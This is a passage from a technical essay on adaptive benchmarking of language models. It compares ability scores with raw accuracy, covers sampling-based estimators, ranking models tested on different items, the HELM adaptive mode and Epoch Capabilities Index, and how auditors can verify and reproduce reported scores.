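Li and colleagues also ranked more than 3,000 models by whole-bank ability and by raw accuracy. The two rankings differed by more than 10 places for between 23 percent (on GSM8K) and 31 percent (on HellaSwag) of the models. Ten places is only about 0.3 percent of a ranking that long. If 3,000 models were spread evenly over 60 percentage points of accuracy, 10 places would be 0.2 points, or about three questions on GSM8K.

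Li and colleagues think ability is a better measure than accuracy. They split each benchmark randomly into halves, ranked the models on each half, and checked how well the two rankings agreed. On WinoGrande, the rank correlation was 0.943 for accuracy and 0.981 for ability. The gains on the other four benchmarks were smaller, and the smallest was 0.002 on HellaSwag. Ability rankings also agreed better across related tests. The correlation between GSM8K and MMLU's elementary mathematics questions was 0.504 for accuracy and 0.738 for ability, and the correlation between MMLU's college and high school chemistry questions was 0.439 for accuracy and 0.904 for ability.

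This is decent evidence that ability is less noisy and captures something that carries over to other tests. But some of the agreement between halves may arise because the item parameters for both halves presumably come from the same calibration.

Ability and accuracy can also be read as different quantities. Accuracy counts every item equally, while ability gives more weight to discriminating items. Suppose a benchmark has 80 algebra items on which models' results are correlated and 20 geometry items that don't follow the same pattern. An ability score will mostly reflect algebra, which makes it more stable but may make it less useful to someone who cares about geometry. Once a model has answered every item, its accuracy on that benchmark can be counted directly, so no ability score can measure it better.

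I think both readings are partly right, and which score to use depends on the claim.

Accuracy is the right measure for showing that one model solved more of the benchmark than another, but ability may well be better for showing that a model is stronger at the skill the benchmark is meant to test.

The conversion can't match every model's actual accuracy, because models with the same accuracy can have different abilities. If every item's discrimination is positive, the test characteristic curve always rises with ability, so converted accuracies put models in the same order as their abilities. In an earlier example, two models both scored 83.3 percent on WinoGrande but had abilities of 1.2 and 0.6. The curve gives the first model a higher accuracy than the second, so at least one of the converted accuracies must be wrong.

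### Drawing questions with known probabilities

The simplest way to avoid relying on the curves is to ask a random sample of questions and report the percentage correct. This estimate is right on average for any model, but it takes many questions to become precise. With 100 questions and a true accuracy of 80 percent, the standard error is 4 percentage points.

Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, keep the random sample but use earlier models' answers to make it more efficient. Their method, Factorized Active Querying, works as follows:

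1. Fit a statistical model to the earlier answers. It resembles IRT, but gives each AI model several abilities instead of one.
2. Start the new model at the average of the earlier ones and predict its chance of success on every question in the bank.
3. Give every question a probability of being drawn. Questions with uncertain answers get a higher probability, and so, early on, do questions that would teach the most about the new model. No question's probability is ever zero.
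4. Draw a question, grade the answer, and compute an estimate of accuracy from that draw.
5. Update the predictions and repeat until the budget runs out, then average the estimates.

The estimate in step 4 is

average prediction + (yⱼ − pⱼ) / (N × qⱼ)

where yⱼ is 1 if the model answered question j correctly and 0 if not, pⱼ is the prediction, and qⱼ is the probability of drawing that question. The second term corrects the average prediction by the error on question j. Dividing by qⱼ makes up for the fact that some questions come up less often than others.

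The predictions don't have to be right, and a bank of four questions shows why. Suppose the model would get the first three right and the last one wrong, so its true accuracy is 75 percent. Reasonable predictions might be 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, while bad ones might be 0.2 for every question.

| Question | Chance of being drawn | Estimate with reasonable predictions | Estimate with bad predictions |
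|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (right) | 10% | 0.95 | 2.20 |
| 2 (right) | 10% | 0.95 | 2.20 |
| 3 (right) | 40% | 1.01 | 0.70 |
| 4 (wrong) | 40% | 0.39 | 0.08 |

Both columns average exactly 0.75 when weighted by the chance of each draw. A single estimate can be absurd, such as 220 percent, but the errors cancel over many draws. Bad predictions only make the estimates more scattered. In this example, estimates based on them would need about seven times as many draws to reach the same precision.

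The cancellation works because the algorithm draws question j with probability qⱼ and weights its error by 1/qⱼ. On average, each question's error counts once, so adding the errors to the predictions gives the true answers. This fails if some qⱼ is zero. Suppose the algorithm never draws questions 1 and 2 and splits its draws evenly between the other two. With the bad predictions, the estimate settles at 0.35 as the number of draws grows, because no draw corrects the predictions for questions 1 and 2.

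An algorithm that always picks the most informative item has this problem, since every other item has zero probability of selection. ATLAS's random choice among five items doesn't solve it, because the rest of the bank has no chance of selection at that step. Both methods can still produce sound ability scores, because if the IRT model is right, the likelihood argument allows a tester to ignore how the items were selected. Without that assumption, the tester has to include the selection probabilities in the calculation.

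Wu and colleagues report a 95 percent confidence interval with each estimate. They prove that its coverage (how often it contains the true accuracy over repeated runs) approaches 95 percent as the number of draws grows. The proof requires the variation between draws to stabilize and no single draw to dominate. Their default setting spreads 5 percent of the probability evenly over the bank, which limits the weight on any one error to 20. In a run of 1,200 draws, the correction from one answer can then move the final estimate by at most about 1.7 points.

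The guarantee is only asymptotic. A standard bound that holds for any number of draws gives a useless interval of plus or minus 157 percentage points with 1,200 draws. But across 2,200 test models with 100 runs each, the ordinary intervals fell less than one point short of 95 percent coverage, even at the smallest budgets.

The method must also be able to draw the same question more than once. When Wu and colleagues excluded questions already drawn but kept the same formulas, coverage dropped substantially at moderate and large budgets.

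### What the gain depends on

Wu and colleagues measure the gain by effective sample size, the number of uniformly drawn questions that would give an equally narrow interval. They used the older half of 4,400 leaderboard models as history and tested on the newer half. With complete histories, the effective sample size was four to five times the actual number of questions. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with about 12,000 questions, 1,500 draws gave an interval as narrow as about 7,500 uniform draws would.

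The gain shrinks when the predictions are worse. It averaged 5.4-fold for the quarter of models whose answers were easiest to predict and 2.6-fold for the hardest quarter, with coverage close to 95 percent in both. When only 0.1 percent of the historical answers were available, most of the gain disappeared. On a benchmark with no historical answers, predictions from another benchmark gave at most a 1.32-fold gain. These figures leave out the extra answers from other models needed to tune the method.

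The comparison may overstate the method's advantage. According to the paper's formula, the uniform baseline divides the number of correct answers by the planned number of questions, not the number actually drawn, which makes it noisier than an ordinary average. For a model with 40 percent accuracy, an ordinary average would have 40 percent less variance, so a fivefold gain over this baseline would be a threefold gain over the average. The 1.32-fold gain would disappear for any model with accuracy above about 24 percent.

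### Models better than any seen before

Both approaches learn from earlier models, but the model people most want to test is often better than all of them. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested 11 ways of predicting whole-benchmark accuracy on 19 benchmarks. In one experiment, they split the models randomly into earlier and new ones. In another, they used the weakest half as the earlier models and the top 30 percent as the new ones. The table gives the average error in percentage points for four of the methods.

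| Method | Random split, 50 questions | Random split, 200 questions | Stronger models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Regression on a random sample | 2.9 | 1.5 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| p-IRT | 3.5 | 1.3 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

On the random split, all three prediction methods beat the plain average. For stronger models, the regression was off by more than 11 points even with 200 questions. p-IRT was much more accurate than the regression, but still worse than the plain average. Zhang and colleagues ran p-IRT on a fixed subset of questions, so these results don't directly test adaptive selection, but an adaptive test that uses p-IRT relies on the same kind of extrapolation.

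Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) works on the same principle as Factorized Active Querying but samples questions uniformly. It predicts the new model's answers from those of earlier models, then corrects the predictions by their average error on the sample. With 50 questions, it was more accurate than the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks for stronger models. But the improvement averaged only 12.6 percent, and it fell to 2.3 percent with 200 questions. Strong models answer less like the earlier ones, so the predictions help less. For these stronger models, the plain average of 100 random questions had an average error of 3.1 points, lower than that of every method limited to 50.

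Later work mostly supports this. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) predicted scores better than earlier methods by choosing questions carefully and using a more flexible regression. Their method also generally did better on model families not used to fit it, but AIPW did best when the new models were stronger than the earlier ones. They found that their regression tends to underrate the best models and overrate the worst, and they advise against using their question subsets for models far outside the original range.

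Wu and colleagues' results are more encouraging. After they removed the newest half of the history, the effective sample size was still 3.3 to 3.6 times the number of questions, by their measure. However, this is an easier test than predicting the top 30 percent from the bottom half, because newer leaderboard models are not always stronger and many are variants of familiar ones.

To check the conversion for a new frontier model, a tester can add randomly drawn benchmark questions to the adaptive test. Suppose the adaptive score converts to 77 percent with little reported error, but the model gets 62 of 100 random questions right. The random result has a standard error of about 5 points, so the 15-point gap is too large to attribute to chance. The tester should report the random-sample figure as the accuracy, and find out why the curves' prediction was off before relying on the ability score.

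## Ranking models that answered different items

A gap between two models on a leaderboard can arise by chance, though readers tend to take rankings at face value. Before trusting the gap, they need to know how easily chance could have produced it, which depends heavily on whether both models answered the same items.

### When both models answer the same items

Suppose models D and E answer the same 500 items, and D gets 70 percent right while E gets 68 percent. The table compares their answers.

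| | E right | E wrong |
|---|---|---|
| D right | 325 | 25 |
| D wrong | 15 | 135 |

An easy item that both models pass, or a hard one that both fail, changes both scores equally, so differences in item difficulty cancel. The whole gap comes from the 40 items on which the models disagree. If s is the share of items with a disagreement, g is the gap and n is the number of items, the standard error of the gap is

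√((s − g²) / n) = √((0.08 − 0.0004) / 500) = 0.0126

or about 1.3 percentage points. If D and E had answered separate random samples of 500 items, the standard error would be

√((0.70 × 0.30 + 0.68 × 0.32) / 500) = 0.0292

or about 2.9 points. To match the paired comparison with separate samples, each model would have to answer about 2,700 items.

Even with pairing, D's lead is only 1.6 standard errors. If the models were equally good, each of the 40 disagreements would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least as uneven as 25 to 15 would occur about 15 percent of the time. For the lead to be significant at the usual 5 percent level, D would have needed to win at least 27 of the 40.

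D's lead on these 500 items is certain. The standard error helps readers judge whether D would also lead on other items of the same kind.

### When the items differ

The standard errors of two adaptive scores combine as if the samples were separate. If each score has a standard error of 0.3, the gap between them has a standard error of √(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.42, and the gap must reach about 0.83 (1.96 standard errors) to be significant at the 5 percent level. At ATLAS's strictest setting, where each score has a standard error of 0.1, the gap must reach 0.28. Both thresholds leave out calibration error, so the real ones are higher.

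Checking whether two error bars overlap is a poor substitute for this calculation. If both scores have a standard error of 0.3, each 95 percent interval extends 0.59 on either side of its score, so the intervals overlap until the gap reaches 1.18. A gap of 1 is significant even though the intervals overlap.

If abilities are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, about a third of all models lie within a band 0.83 wide centered on the average. A band 0.28 wide contains 11 percent of models, which is more than 300 places in a ranking of 3,000.

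The 0.83 threshold also applies only if the tester chose the two models before seeing the scores. Among ten equally able models with standard errors of 0.3, the highest and lowest scores will differ by 0.92 on average by chance. A tester would need to require a gap of about 1.34 to keep the risk of finding any false difference among the ten at 5 percent.

An adaptive score uses estimates of item difficulty to adjust for it. A paired comparison, in which two models answer the same items, cancels the difficulty without estimating it. Sharing items helps because errors in the IRT parameters then mostly cancel. If the IRT model and its parameters were exactly right, sharing items would not make the estimated gap between the models' ability scores any more precise.

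Li and colleagues found that ATLAS tests share 11 to 24 percent of their items, or about 4 to 17 items in tests of 30 to 89. If item errors are independent and two models' tests share a fifth of their items, the calibration error in the gap between the models' scores is only about a tenth smaller than if the tests shared none.

The shared items are also too few to support a separate paired comparison. If two equally able models disagree on five items, one of them will win all five by chance 6 percent of the time. The shared items are a biased sample too, because models that answer an early item differently tend to receive different items afterwards.

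The overlap figures are averages over all pairs of models. Models of similar ability probably share more items than average, because the algorithm selects their items from the same part of the bank. This helps a little when two models have close scores, which is when a fair comparison matters most.

### Is it fair to ask different questions?

The main argument for adaptive ranking is that a common set of items can't suit every model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o1 and o3, which would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, so the benchmark wouldn't show a difference between them. On a fixed form of 100 items with discrimination 1 and difficulty 0, models with abilities of 3 and 3.5 would get about 95 and 97 right, and the gap between their ability estimates would have a standard error of about 0.76. If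 each model instead answered 100 items with difficulty equal to its ability, the standard error would be about 0.28.

Li and colleagues add that a precision-based stopping rule measures every model about equally well. A fixed form measures models at either end of the scale less precisely, which their developers could reasonably call unfair.

The argument for common items is that they treat models equally, and they also make a ranking easier to explain and contest. Anyone can understand that D solved 25 items that E missed and E solved 15 that D missed. On an adaptive test, explaining why a model with 50 percent correct ranks above one with 55 percent requires item curves and a calibration set. If E's developer shows that one of D's 25 wins came from a bad answer key, anyone can correct that item for both models and count again. On an adaptive test, only one of the models may have received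 that item, and marking it differently would have changed which items came next.

A test that gives every model the same items can still treat them unequally, because one developer may have trained on leaked copies or some items may suit one model family. An adaptive test treats models equally in another sense, by applying the same selection rule to each.

The arguments for precision seem stronger when a company is tracking its own progress. But if a contract or a regulatory duty depends on which of two models is ahead, the case for giving both models the same items is much better, because the losing developer will want to check the result.

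### Stopping when the order is clear

Ranking models doesn't require equally precise scores for all of them. If one model is far ahead of the rest, asking it more questions is unnecessary. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) presents an adaptive method based on this idea. The method also works for tasks such as summarising and translation, where a grader scores each answer between 0 and 1 instead of marking it right or wrong.

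The method predicts an average score μ from the usual curve, with the same discrimination for every item, and assumes that actual scores vary around it with variance kμ(1 − μ). The constant k measures how noisy the scores are. The confidence that model i is better than model j is

Φ((θᵢ − θⱼ) / √(SEᵢ² + SEⱼ²))

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. The ranking then proceeds as follows:

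1. Give every model at least ten items, choosing the most informative one each time.
2. Rank the models by estimated ability and calculate the confidence for each pair of neighbours in the ranking.
3. Among the models in pairs that are still uncertain, pick the one with the highest value of SE² / ((n + 1) × c), where n is the number of items it has answered and c is its cost per item.
4. Give that model its most informative unused item, update its score, and go back to step 2.
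5. Stop when every pair of neighbours is clearly ordered or the budget runs out. Report any pair that is still uncertain as a tie.

Suppose that after 15 items each, models F and G have abilities of 0.8 and 0.4, with standard errors of 0.20 and 0.25. The confidence that F is better is Φ(0.4 / 0.32), or 89 percent, so testing continues. If an item costs 1 cent on F and 5 cents on G, the formula in step 3 gives 0.0025 for F and 0.0008 for G. F gets the next item even though G's score is less certain, because testing either model helps settle the order and F is much cheaper to test.

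The paper's stopping threshold is ambiguous. At a 95 percent confidence setting, the text requires a 97.5 percent probability that one model is better, but the pseudocode requires only 95 percent. If each model's score has a standard error of 0.3, the scores must differ by 0.83 under the first threshold and 0.70 under the second. Anyone publishing a ranking from this method should say which threshold they used.

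Balkır and colleagues tested the method on five datasets, using nine combinations of dataset and scoring metric. They repeatedly calibrated it on 17 models, used it to rank four others, and compared the result with the ranking by average score on the full dataset. With about 20 items per model, or 2 percent of the full evaluation, the method's ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.75 with the full ranking. Kendall correlation is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. On average, the method therefore ordered about 5.25 of the six pairs in each group of four correctly, compared with about 4.9 for the same number of randomly chosen items.

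With its confidence setting at 95 percent, the method was right 99 percent of the time when it declared one model better than another. It achieved this partly by reporting 51 percent of pairs as ties, while the full data left only 26 percent unresolved. When the task was finding personal information in documents, those figures were 61 percent and 7 percent. That caution seems reasonable with 20 items per model, but a reported tie is not evidence that two models are equally good.

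The 99 percent is also an average over pairs of models, and a ranking contains several pairs. Balkır and colleagues calculate that if five neighbouring models were really equal and each comparison had a 5 percent error rate, the chance of at least one false ordering would be about 18 percent. The same formula gives about 62 percent for 20 models. They mention that stricter thresholds would fix this but would require more items, which might cancel much of the saving in items.

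Checking the confidence after every item adds to the risk, because a chance run of good answers can end the test too early. With ordinary significance tests, ten evenly spaced checks at the 5 percent level raise the false-positive rate to about 19 percent. The high measured accuracy suggests that repeated checking did little harm here, but most of the pairs in the experiment differed, and a leaderboard of near-equal models would be a harder test.

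### Keeping some items in common

A tester can keep part of the benefit of pairing without running the whole benchmark on every model, for example by giving them all a common block of anchor items before the adaptive part. If D and E disagreed on 8 percent of items, as before, a random block of 100 would measure the gap between them with a standard error of 2.8 points. That is precise enough to show that an adaptive ranking is badly wrong, but not to rank two models with similar scores. A 2-point gap would need about 760 common items to reach significance.

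A fixed subset of informative items gives every model the same short test. Balkır and colleagues built such a subset from the items that best separated their calibration models. It did nearly as well as the adaptive method, with an average correlation of 0.71 compared with 0.75. Each method was best on four of the nine combinations.

The fixed subset and the adaptive method differed more when the models came from families outside the calibration set. The fixed subset ranked these models perfectly on five of the nine combinations, but its correlation was around −0.3 on both combinations that used TruthfulQA, where the adaptive method scored 0.57 and 0.87. The experiment ranked only three models, so this is weak evidence against fixed subsets. With three models, a correlation of −0.33 means that two of the three pairs were in the wrong order.

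Fixed subsets also vary in how well they measure ability. Li and colleagues tested fixed subsets from MetaBench, a collection of shortened benchmarks, and found an average ability error of 0.07 on TruthfulQA and 1.57 on HellaSwag. Any part of the HellaSwag error that shifted every model equally would not affect the ranking, so a tester choosing a subset for ranking should check the order directly. Developers can also easily train on a subset once it is published.

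For important rankings, the best compromise is probably to use the adaptive test to find the close competitors and then give those models the whole benchmark. Suppose 20 models take 50 adaptive items each, and the top four then answer all 1,000 items in the bank. This takes at most 5,000 answers, instead of 20,000 for a full evaluation of every model, and allows a paired comparison of the top four on all 1,000 items.

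The tester should rank the finalists by their full results alone, because a model that led the adaptive stage was probably a little lucky. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar "winner's curse" in adaptive benchmarking, but there "adaptive" refers to tuning prompts on benchmark questions, not to choosing items.

### HELM's adaptive mode

HELM, the large benchmark collection whose cost helped motivate adaptive testing, added an adaptive mode in June 2025. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*, by Truong, Tu and colleagues, calibrated a Rasch model on 183 language models' answers to more than 78,000 questions from 22 datasets. In 83 percent of random pairs of one correct and one wrong held-out answer, the Rasch model predicted a higher chance of success for the correct one.

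They also report that estimated ability and average score rank models identically when all models answer the same questions. The rankings would match even if the Rasch model fitted the data badly, because it assumes that all questions have equal discrimination, which makes estimated ability depend only on the number of correct answers. The match is therefore not evidence that ability estimates rank models correctly in adaptive tests, where models answer different questions.

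The adaptive mode's demonstration used one model outside the calibration set, Llama 3.1 8B, on Civil Comments, a dataset about toxic online comments. Over the first 200 questions, adaptive selection came closer to the model's whole-dataset ability than random selection did. Because the demonstration covered only one model, it can't show how reliably the mode ranks several.

Truong and colleagues published the difficulty of every calibrated question and the code that estimates it, so an outsider with a model's test path can recalculate its score. The announcement does not include error bars for rankings or a plan for recalibration. A published HELM adaptive score should therefore come with its standard error and the version of the difficulty file.

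### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, ranks models that took different benchmarks. It is not an adaptive test, because Epoch AI collects whatever results exist and no algorithm chooses what each model takes. The version that Ho and colleagues fitted in 2025 had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of the possible results were missing. The index now uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

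Epoch AI uses the two-parameter model with whole benchmarks in place of items, so each benchmark has its own difficulty and slope. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks to each other. To fix the scale, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

Ho and colleagues drew error bars by moving one model's capability until the fit became 5 percent worse, which shows sensitivity but doesn't correspond to any particular probability. The index has since switched to a Bayesian fit. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) says this gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparison of models. Each score now has a 90 percent credible interval (Epoch AI, *Methodology*). Because the fit estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, the intervals include uncertainty about the benchmarks' parameters, which the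 standard errors from ATLAS and Fluid Benchmarking leave out.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no intervals because they define the scale. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to those two, which can make two models look harder to separate than they are. Suppose that on the raw scale, model X is 1.6 units above GPT-5 and model Y is 1.4 units above it. If GPT-5 is 2 units above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, X scores 166 and Y scores 164. If GPT-5 is only 1.6 units above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, X scores 170 and Y scores 167.5. Uncertainty about this distance widens both intervals until they overlap, although X is ahead in both cases.

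A better comparison counts how often X beats Y across the many plausible sets of parameters that the Bayesian fit produces. Published intervals allow only a rough version of this. In a table from Epoch AI, o1 scores 142.7 (interval 140.9 to 143.7) and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 144.6 (142.6 to 147.3). If the errors were normal and independent, the probability that Gemini 2.5 Pro is ahead would be about 88 percent, which is suggestive but would count as a tie under the 95 percent rule.

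These probabilities still depend on the assumption that one number can describe a model. GPT-6 Astra ranked first with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, but Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports the opposite order on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167 and Astra 164. A model's rank therefore depends partly on which benchmarks it took.

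A model's index score may also depend on which results its developer chose to publish. If a developer leaves out a bad result, the selection depends on a result that isn't in the record, so the argument for ignoring adaptive item selection doesn't apply. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges the risk of cherry-picking, which Epoch AI reduces by running its own evaluations and collecting results from independent leaderboards.

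Small technical choices can also affect rankings. The Bayesian fit cannot use scores of exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch AI changes them to 0.001 and 0.999. Tim H (2026) criticises this step in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The sensitivity is plausible, because the fit uses the logarithm of a score's distance from 1. That logarithm is −6.9 for a score of 0.999 and −9.2 for 0.9999, although both could stand for the same perfect result. The rankings of the strongest models are the most likely to be affected, because those models get perfect scores most often.

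Epoch AI publishes its code and warns in its FAQ that a model's score may shift slightly when new data arrive, even if nobody has retested that model. It may also change the index's two reference points in future. Anyone comparing two models on the index should therefore take both scores from the same release and give the release date.

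## Re-running and verifying a reported score

A release date identifies which version of a ranking a score came from, but it doesn't show that anyone calculated the score correctly. How much an outsider can check depends on what the tester shares, which is sometimes only the score.

### The miscalculated GMAT scores

In 2000, an error in a scoring program gave nearly 1,000 people lower GMAT scores than they deserved, according to *Test company*, a 2001 AP story. ETS, which ran the test at the time, notified them in December. *ETS Loses GMAT Contract*, by the ETS critic FairTest, dates the tests to February and March and says that ETS took ten months to admit the error, which agrees with AP's dates. Business schools had already rejected many of the applicants by then, according to a FairTest statement reported in the education magazine Diverse. Brigham Young University invited seven people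 it had rejected to resubmit their applications.

None of these people could have found the error by checking their own answers. On a simple paper test, anyone with the answer key can count the correct answers. Checking an adaptive score also requires the item parameters and the scoring rule, which the test-takers didn't have.

The same problem came up in 2001, when about 3,200 of 55,000 GMAT test-takers reported seeing a computer error message and hundreds of people complained about low scores. ETS told the Associated Press that the message hadn't affected anyone's score and that people often do worse on the real exam than in practice. That may well have been true, but nobody outside the company could check.

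### What an auditor can check

| What the auditor has | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|
| The score alone | Nothing |
| The items, the rules and the model, but no test path | Whether a new run gives a similar score |
| The test path, item parameters and rules | The exact score, and whether each item was a permitted choice |
| All of these, plus the item texts and raw outputs | Whether the grades are right |
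| All of these, plus the model | Whether the model still gives the same answers |

Recalculating a score from the test path takes little work. At model B's reported ability of 1.45, the chances of success on its five items are 0.81, 0.72, 0.61, 0.49 and 0.37. They add up to 3.0, the number B got right, so the score is correct. If the tester had reported 1.95, the chances would have added up to 3.5, and the auditor would have known something was wrong.

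The path also lets the auditor check whether the tester followed the rule for choosing items. After four answers, B's estimate was 1.92, so the rule required the fifth item to be the one at difficulty 2. In ATLAS, every item after the first must be among the five most informative unused items at the running estimate. The algorithm that Li and colleagues describe returns the full list of items and answers with each score. They have also published their code and item banks, so an outsider can make both checks on any ATLAS path a tester releases.

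Recalculating a score takes the grades as given, which can be misleading. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) report an example in *Every Eval Ever*, from re-running three language models on fourteen HELM benchmarks. On one reasoning benchmark, the official outputs of Pythia, an open model, were empty and had therefore scored zero. In the local run, the same model gave real answers, some of them correct. The grades alone would have made Pythia look as if it had failed every question, but the raw outputs showed that it had probably never had a chance to answer.

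### What to record

Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, reviewed 119 papers on cheaper evaluation. They point out that adaptive tests give models different test paths, which makes scores harder to compare and reproduce, and they call for complete test-path logs. For an auditor to repeat every step, a log needs to contain:

- the version of the item bank, with the text and answer key of each item
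- the item parameters, the form of the curve and the calibration they came from
- the scoring rule, including the prior and the starting ability
- the selection and stopping rules, the random seed and the version of the testing software
- the exact model version, the date, and the software and hardware that ran it
- the full prompts, the decoding settings, the token limit and any tools
- for each item, in order, the raw output, the answer extracted from it, the grade and any retries
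- an identifier for the run, and a list of all other runs of the same model

The software version can change which items a model gets. ATLAS averages over all possible abilities after each answer, and a program has to approximate that average. Two programs that round differently may swap the items ranked fifth and sixth, and the same random seed can then lead to different items.

Item numbers are not enough to identify the items either. When Batzner and colleagues repeated a HELM test on matching product descriptions, they followed the official recipe but got a completely different set of examples because the data-processing software had changed the order of the rows. A tester can prevent this by recording a hash of each item's text. A hash is a short code computed from the text. Changing one letter gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second text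 with the same code.

Current practice falls far short of this list. Every Eval Ever, a shared file format and public collection of results, covered 22,235 models in May 2026. Batzner and colleagues found that 98 percent of its rows omit which service or platform ran the model. On average across the 31 source formats, only 23 percent of rows include the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are.

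The format itself would suit adaptive tests fairly well. One file describes the run, and an optional second file can hold the prompt, output and score for every item. The format has no standard place for item parameters, priors or selection rules, but testers could put these in its field for additional details until the project adds standard fields for them.

### Why a second run gives a different score

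An auditor who has the items but not the test path has to run the test again. The new score will rarely match the reported one exactly, because the test selects items randomly and the model samples its answers.

Setting the temperature to zero removes random sampling, because the model then always picks the most probable next word, but scores can still differ between inference engines, the programs that run trained models. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five models on five engines and a reference program, keeping the weights, prompts, hardware and decoding settings the same. DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, a small reasoning model, scored 78.5 percent on GSM8K with the reference program and 61.9 percent with an engine called Ollama. On an item bank where every item had the same difficulty and a discrimination of 1, that gap would be about 0.8 units of ability.

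Most of this gap came from hidden defaults. Ollama penalised repeated words, which hurts a model that reasons at length. It also added an extra start marker to the prompt, even when the researchers had set it to leave the prompt unchanged. Turning off the penalty raised the score by 11.7 points, and removing the marker raised it by 7.4 in a separate test. A log should therefore contain the tokens that reached the model, since these may differ from the prompt the tester wrote.

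Smaller differences in score remain even when the settings match. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add them can slightly change the result. When two words are almost equally likely, that slight change can alter which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may then be different. In one case, turning off a feature that reuses earlier calculations changed the score on GPQA Diamond by 3.5 points, or seven questions out of 198. These effects raised some scores and lowered others, so no inference engine gives the "true" score.

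Repeating a test on one engine will not reveal differences between engines. In most of the combinations that Pape and colleagues tried, the GPQA Diamond score was identical in all twelve repeats but differed between engines. They recommend reporting variation between repeats separately from variation between engines. Their tests ran one question at a time on fixed hardware. Scores from commercial services probably vary more, because these services process many requests together and update their systems without notice.

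On an adaptive test, a changed answer also changes the items that follow, as happened with model C because of the bad answer key. On a HELM test of factual knowledge, Batzner and colleagues found that about 92 percent of the marks in their run matched the official run. At that rate, two runs of a 41-item adaptive test would match throughout only about 3 percent of the time, even with no randomness in the selection rule. An auditor should therefore expect a re-run to give a different sequence of items.

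### How close a second run should be

When scores each have a standard error of 0.3, the 0.83 threshold for comparing two models also applies to two runs of one model, if the runs share few items. An auditor who wants at most a 5 percent risk of a false accusation has to accept any smaller gap. A single re-run is therefore a weak check, because if the tester had inflated the score by 0.5, the gap would exceed 0.83 only about 22 percent of the time.

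Averaging many re-runs removes the auditor's own random error, but the reported score keeps its error of 0.3, so the limit can't fall below 0.59. Shared items also make the comparison more precise, because a model usually answers the same item the same way. If the two runs share half their items and the model answers those identically, the standard error of the gap falls from 0.42 to about 0.30.

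Re-runs are more useful if the tester publishes the results of several. Ten runs of the same model on the same system give an estimate of the spread in scores that is accurate to within about 25%. If the spread is much larger than the reported standard error, the score is less certain than the tester says. A smaller spread is only weak reassurance, because a model that repeats the same mistakes on the same items will get very consistent scores.

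An auditor who has the test path can do better by asking the model the same items again and comparing the answers one by one. This removes the variation from item selection and shows which answers differ, so the auditor can read those outputs and look for a cause.

### Reporting only the best run

A tester who runs an adaptive test several times can publish the highest score without disclosing the others. If the runs are independent and their scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the highest score will be too high on average by the amounts below.

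| Runs | Average inflation of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 0.56 |

Recalculation cannot catch this, because the published run really happened and its score follows from its path. A single re-run will usually miss it too, since an inflation of 0.35 is well inside the 0.83 limit. Re-running the tests of many models would reveal it. If a developer reported the best of five runs for each of 20 models and an auditor re-ran each test once, the reported scores would be higher than the auditor's by 0.35 on average, which is more than four standard errors of the average gap.

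The same thing can happen without intent to mislead. A team may fix a problem with the prompt after a disappointing run, or try a second engine, and stop when the result looks right. This would do less harm if the team were equally suspicious of high scores.

The remedy is to announce the number of runs in advance and report all of them, with their average as the main score. Averaging five independent runs also cuts the random error from 0.3 to 0.13. Every Eval Ever gives each run its own identifier and keeps conflicting results visible. But contributors still choose what to submit, so a missing run can be detected only if somebody other than the tester records each run when it starts.

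### Checking a test without giving away the questions

Outsiders can check the answer key for errors only if they can read the test items, but published items end up in training data. If the tester keeps the items secret, only the tester can look for those errors.

Secrecy is also hard to maintain. A website called Scoretop posted GMAT questions that were still in use. FairTest's *GMAT Cheating Scandal Illustrates Computerized Testing Vulnerability* (2008) warned that more than 6,000 people who had used the site might lose their scores. GMAC (2008), which owns the GMAT, cancelled 84 scores after its investigation. Keeping questions secret is harder still with AI models, because a developer that runs its model on its own servers can record every item a tester sends. An adaptive test sends only a few dozen items at a time, but its selection rule keeps choosing the most informative ones.

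Keeping test items secret conflicts only partly with checking a score, because recalculating the score does not require the text of the items. A tester can publish item numbers, parameters and marks while keeping every question secret. An auditor needs the text only to check the answer keys and the grading, or to run the test again, and several arrangements allow this without publishing the item bank.

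**A trusted third party** can inspect the secret question bank, read the outputs and repeat the test. This works with any model and requires no new technology. But everyone else has to rely on the third party's skill and independence, so it should at least publish what it checked and how large the differences were. ACARA's outside experts had seen the NAPLAN data, but their assurances did not settle that dispute because critics couldn't see the details.

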